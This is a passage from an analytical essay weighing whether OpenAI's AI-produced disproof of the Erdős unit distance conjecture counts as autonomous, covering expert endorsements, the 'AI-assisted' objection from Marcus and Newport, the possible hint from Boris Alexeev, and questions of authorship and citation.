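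In the broad sense, the disproof was not autonomous, because people chose the problem, checked the proof and rewrote it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have meant the word that way. It ended its announcement by saying that people choose the problems that matter, interpret the results and decide what to pursue next. On the OpenAI Podcast, one of the researchers said that the company wanted mathematicians to direct its models at problems they think are important, and wasn't racing to solve as many Erdős problems as it could.

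The process that OpenAI calls completely automated includes slightly more than the narrow sense requires, since AI also wrote the prompt and did the first check. This adds little to the claim, because the prompt restates a published conjecture and nobody accepted the proof based only on the AI grader's assessment.

### The case for narrow autonomy

In the narrow sense, the claim depends on four premises:

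1. The model received the published prompt and no hints about the problem.
2. Nobody steered the model before it answered.
3. The published answer is the one the model gave.
4. That answer is a correct proof.

Outsiders have confirmed that the proof is correct. They have only OpenAI's word that the published answer is verbatim, though the uncorrected formatting errors make this easy to believe. Only people inside the company can know whether anyone gave the model hints or steered it.

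Gowers nevertheless endorses the whole claim. In his comments for Alon and colleagues, he calls the disproof the first case of AI solving a famous open problem with "no human intervention once it had been trained and then given the problem". His wording matches the narrow sense almost exactly and explicitly excludes the training and the choice of problem. Litt writes in the same paper that this is the first result "produced autonomously by an AI that I find exciting in itself". Earlier results had interested him as signs of what was coming. He said much the same to Scientific American, which noted that he had checked the proof for OpenAI but was not involved with the company.

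Both are good judges of how impressive the result is, but they had no more direct knowledge than other outsiders of whether anyone helped the model. Both first heard about the result from OpenAI staff.

Other endorsements seem to originate with OpenAI too, and none is independent evidence about the run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the whole process seemed to have been one-shot, and that Lijie Chen, his former student, "simply gave GPT the problem". Aaronson may have heard this from Chen, but he also identified the model as GPT-5.5 Pro, which contradicts OpenAI's account. The reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists the announcement as the first widely publicised example of an autonomous AI system producing a one-shot disproof of a long-standing conjecture.

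The better evidence is indirect. OpenAI later found that its model solved the problem about half the time when it had enough computation. If that is right, staff had no need to steer the model, because they could have got a proof by running it again. The measurement is OpenAI's own, but Anthropic's results with Mythos make it more believable that a model could do this. A false claim would also have been risky, because at least five employees (Chen, Wu, Wei, Sellke and Sawhney) were close enough to the work to notice it, and any of them could have exposed it.

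So the narrow claim is probably true, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

### Marcus and the "AI-assisted" objection

In *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, Gasarch presents Gary Marcus as the main dissenter, who argues that the proof was AI-assisted and not AI-generated. The day after the announcement, Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, but urged readers to be sceptical. Most of the argument people attribute to him comes from an email by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, which Marcus quotes at length and with approval.

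Newport writes that the model "helped" to identify a counterexample. In his account, it produced a long transcript of its reasoning, and professional mathematicians found the counterexample in the transcript, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a short proof in a standard style. He compares the model to the software that let architects such as Frank Gehry design more daring buildings. The software made them more capable, though it wasn't a better architect than they were.

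The answer OpenAI published is a three-page proof that states its own conclusion, so mathematicians didn't have to search a transcript for the counterexample. If they had found it that way, "AI-assisted" would be a fair description, because recognising the one good idea in 125 pages of mostly failed ones is a large part of solving a problem. Thinking they did is an understandable mistake, because OpenAI released the long chain of thought and the heavily edited proof on the same day, and the model's answer appears a few pages into the edited file.

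Newport's comparison with architecture has a similar weakness. An architect has a building in mind and uses software to check whether it will stand. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have had a construction in mind, and the company's own mathematicians at first doubted that the answer was right. The comparison fits much better with later work, in which people such as Eric Naslund used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to improve the exponent of a construction they already understood.

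Newport also makes a point in OpenAI's favour. He thinks the real technical news is that a model reached the result by reasoning, without the intricate scaffolding most AI systems for mathematics rely on. So he agrees with OpenAI about much of what happened during the run, and disagrees mainly about what happened just after it.

Marcus makes a different point, that outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the model, what it cost to run, how it performs on other benchmarks, or how many prompts the company tried. "We have a numerator but not a denominator," he writes. OpenAI still hasn't answered most of these questions. The answers matter a great deal for judging how much to expect from such a model, but they wouldn't show whether someone helped it in the run that succeeded. Even if it had failed 99 times before, it could still have succeeded without help.

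Some commenters on Marcus's post went much further. One suggested that Sellke and Sawhney, with Chen's help, had tailored the model to this problem and repeatedly adjusted its scaffolding, reading material and grader until it "was able to tumble over the finishing line". The commenter offered no evidence for this. According to the researchers, Sawhney at first dismissed the finished proof, which would be odd if he had spent weeks guiding the model towards it.

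Gasarch finds it hard to choose between "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" and suspects there is "more of a continuum". He settles on "AI-generated" because he trusts Alon and his co-authors. His trust in them is a good reason to believe the proof, but a weaker reason to believe the account of how it was produced, since they had to rely on OpenAI for that.

It is still useful to think of autonomy as a continuum. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem was clearly computer-assisted, because they devised the strategy and used a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. GPT-5.5's later disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which needed some steering, was more autonomous, and the original disproof was more autonomous still. An AI that picked its own problem and persuaded mathematicians to care about the answer would be more autonomous than any of these. But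 a single scale doesn't show which part of the work people helped with. A hint about number fields and a month of proofreading might take up the same amount of someone's time, and only the hint would have helped to find the proof.

### Boris Alexeev's suggestion

Sceptics found a more specific objection in Tsimerman's comments for the companion paper. He had looked for a counterexample in number fields of bounded degree, at Boris Alexeev's suggestion. The essayist vzocca points out that Alexeev works for OpenAI, calls his suggestion "the exact approach" that led to the disproof, and concludes that someone supervising or developing the model already had the key insight.

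Alexeev was working at OpenAI by late June, when he announced the complete Lean proof he had produced with the company's Sol model. vzocca also lists him as an author of a paper on one of OpenAI's earlier Erdős results, which dates from March. He had studied unit distances before that. MathWorld's *Maximally Dense Unit-Distance Graph* credits Alexeev and two co-authors with finding, for each number of points up to 21, all the arrangements with the most unit distances.

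None of this shows that Alexeev took part in the run. OpenAI doesn't mention him in its announcement, and the three researchers didn't mention him on the podcast. Tsimerman doesn't say when Alexeev made the suggestion or whether he had joined OpenAI by then. vzocca reasonably suspects that Alexeev was involved "in some capacity", but infers this only from Alexeev's job and interests.

vzocca is also wrong about the mathematics. Alexeev suggested fields of bounded degree, and the model's construction works only because the degree grows without limit. Tsimerman writes that letting the degree increase did occur to him, but he doesn't attribute that idea to Alexeev.

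Still, the suggestion would have been a valuable hint. It combines the first two hints in the series Gowers proposed, which were to look for a counterexample and to generalise Erdős's construction. If someone had given it to the model, the result would not have been autonomous even in the narrow sense. The published prompt contains neither hint. In the rewritten chain of thought, the model arrives at number fields by itself after failing to prove the conjecture.

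Alexeev could more easily have influenced the choice of problem. An employee who suspected the conjecture was false would have had good reason to want it in the test collection. There is no evidence that this happened, and the problem was famous enough for anyone to have picked it. If it did happen, Alexeev helped only in the broad sense.

### A student with a library

Suppose a professor gives a graduate student the same page that OpenAI gave its model, and a library card. The student returns with a three-page disproof of the conjecture. The professor's colleagues check the argument, and a friend helps write it up more clearly. Most mathematicians would say that the student had solved the problem alone. Keith Devlin similarly writes in *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem*, a column for the Mathematical Association of America, that a graduate student who had done what the model did "would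 now be a celebrity".

The model's web access doesn't weaken OpenAI's claim, just as a library card wouldn't weaken a student's claim to have solved a problem alone. Nobody had published the counterexample, so the model couldn't have looked it up. The claim would be weaker if the model had posted a question on MathOverflow and an expert had suggested letting the degree grow, because someone would then have helped with this particular problem. The researchers described the model visiting websites, but nobody has reported it sending anyone a question.

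*FrontierMath Erdős*, the report on Epoch AI's benchmark, lists as one weakness of announced AI results that it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data. For the unit distance problem, the outside mathematicians have largely settled this by tracing most of the ingredients to earlier papers.

The professor's colleagues might say that they could have found the counterexample themselves if someone had asked them to look. Wood believes something similar about the experts who wrote the companion paper. She may be right, but that would only mean the problem was easier than its reputation, at least for a group with the right mix of knowledge. It wouldn't change who found the counterexample. Her experts would also have started with an advantage, because in her scenario someone asks them to find a counterexample, while the student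 and the model had to decide for themselves whether to look for one. Wood offers her view as a warning against hasty conclusions about what people and AI can each do, not as an objection to autonomy.

Staff can return a model to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a student, so the comparison fails in that respect. vzocca argues that OpenAI could have steered its model this way without leaving a trace in the text.

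Steering of this kind can make a model much more likely to find a proof. Suppose that a proof requires ten good decisions in a row, and that the model has an even chance of getting each one right. Without steering, it would get all ten right in one run out of 1,024 on average. If someone caught each bad decision and had the model try it again, the model would need about ten retries on average to finish the proof.

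But that person would have to recognise the model's bad decisions as it made them. The proof's central idea looked so unpromising that the model set it aside twice, and a supervisor who didn't know the answer could easily have steered the model away from it. On the OpenAI Podcast, one of the researchers who worked on the model said the proof was well above his "mathematical pay grade". OpenAI employed people with much more mathematical training, so steering remains possible, but the people known to have run the model would have found it difficult.

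### Why the proof has no human authors

OpenAI is the only author listed on the proof. One reader of *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* considered this a misrepresentation. Gasarch replied that perhaps Chen, Sellke and Sawhney should have been authors, but later deferred to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who disagreed in the comments. Bubeck called the result an achievement of the whole company, because creating a model that can produce it takes so much work, and wrote that "Singling out humans at the end of the funnel is simply inappropriate."

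If the narrow claim is true, Bubeck has a point about the three employees. Chen gave the model a problem posed by someone else and worded by an AI, and Sellke and Sawhney checked the answer. Mathematicians usually thank people for such work in the acknowledgements.

His argument for crediting the company is less convincing. Mathematicians who rely on software cite it, but they don't normally make its developers co-authors. And if building the model deserves authorship, OpenAI could have listed everyone who built it. Physicists do this routinely. In 2015, a joint paper by two teams at CERN on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors.

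Even the outside mathematicians gave credit in different ways. Alon and colleagues, including Sawin, attribute the theorem to "an internal model at OpenAI". In the abstract of his own paper, made public the same day, Sawin credits "a team at OpenAI, who proved the same result", though with an unspecified exponent.

The same question applies to the prize, on a smaller scale. Bloom writes that the AI has "unambiguously" solved a 500-dollar Erdős problem. When Andrew Mayne asked on the podcast how to collect the money, the researchers said that winners usually just frame the cheque. They suggested hanging this one in "Sam's office", presumably that of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

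Authorship also shows who is responsible for a paper. OpenAI writes that people edited the model's solution and added the references, but it doesn't name those people, so readers who find a mistake or a missing reference can complain only to the company.

OpenAI published the file on its own website and does not appear to have submitted it to a journal or to arXiv, the public archive where mathematicians usually post new papers. Sawin's paper and the nine-author companion paper are both on arXiv. The archive records when each paper arrived and keeps every earlier version, so readers can see what changed. A company can replace a file on its own server without leaving such a record.

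### Credit for earlier work

Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, says the disproof challenges norms of mathematics, including crediting ideas, checking proofs and keeping research open to everyone. Wood's complaint about the missing references is the clearest example of the problem with credit, although the editors, not the model, chose which papers to cite.

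Wood is more worried about later papers. She expects many papers to include ideas suggested by AI, and wants mathematicians to agree on how to cite the sources of those ideas. For example, someone might ask a model how to make chosen primes split in an infinite tower of fields. If the model explains the method of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna without naming them, and the person uses it in a paper, the three mathematicians get no credit. Nobody has been dishonest, since the person may never have heard of them.

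A chain of thought can show which earlier results a model drew on, whereas people often can't reconstruct where their own ideas came from. The rewritten chain of thought for the unit distance problem, for instance, mentions Hajir and Maire, although the model's final answer doesn't. But a summary like this may omit some of the model's other sources.

In his comments for Alon and colleagues, Victor Wang asks whether a citation is enough. He writes about an implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies, and wonders whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI to use their papers to produce headline results that could be worth a lot of money to its owner. He also asks whether mathematicians who share their work freely with one another also mean to share it freely with AI.

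OpenAI did cite the three mathematicians in the edited proof, and academic authors aren't normally expected to do more. The mathematicians published the cited paper in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so they are very unlikely to have had such a use in mind.
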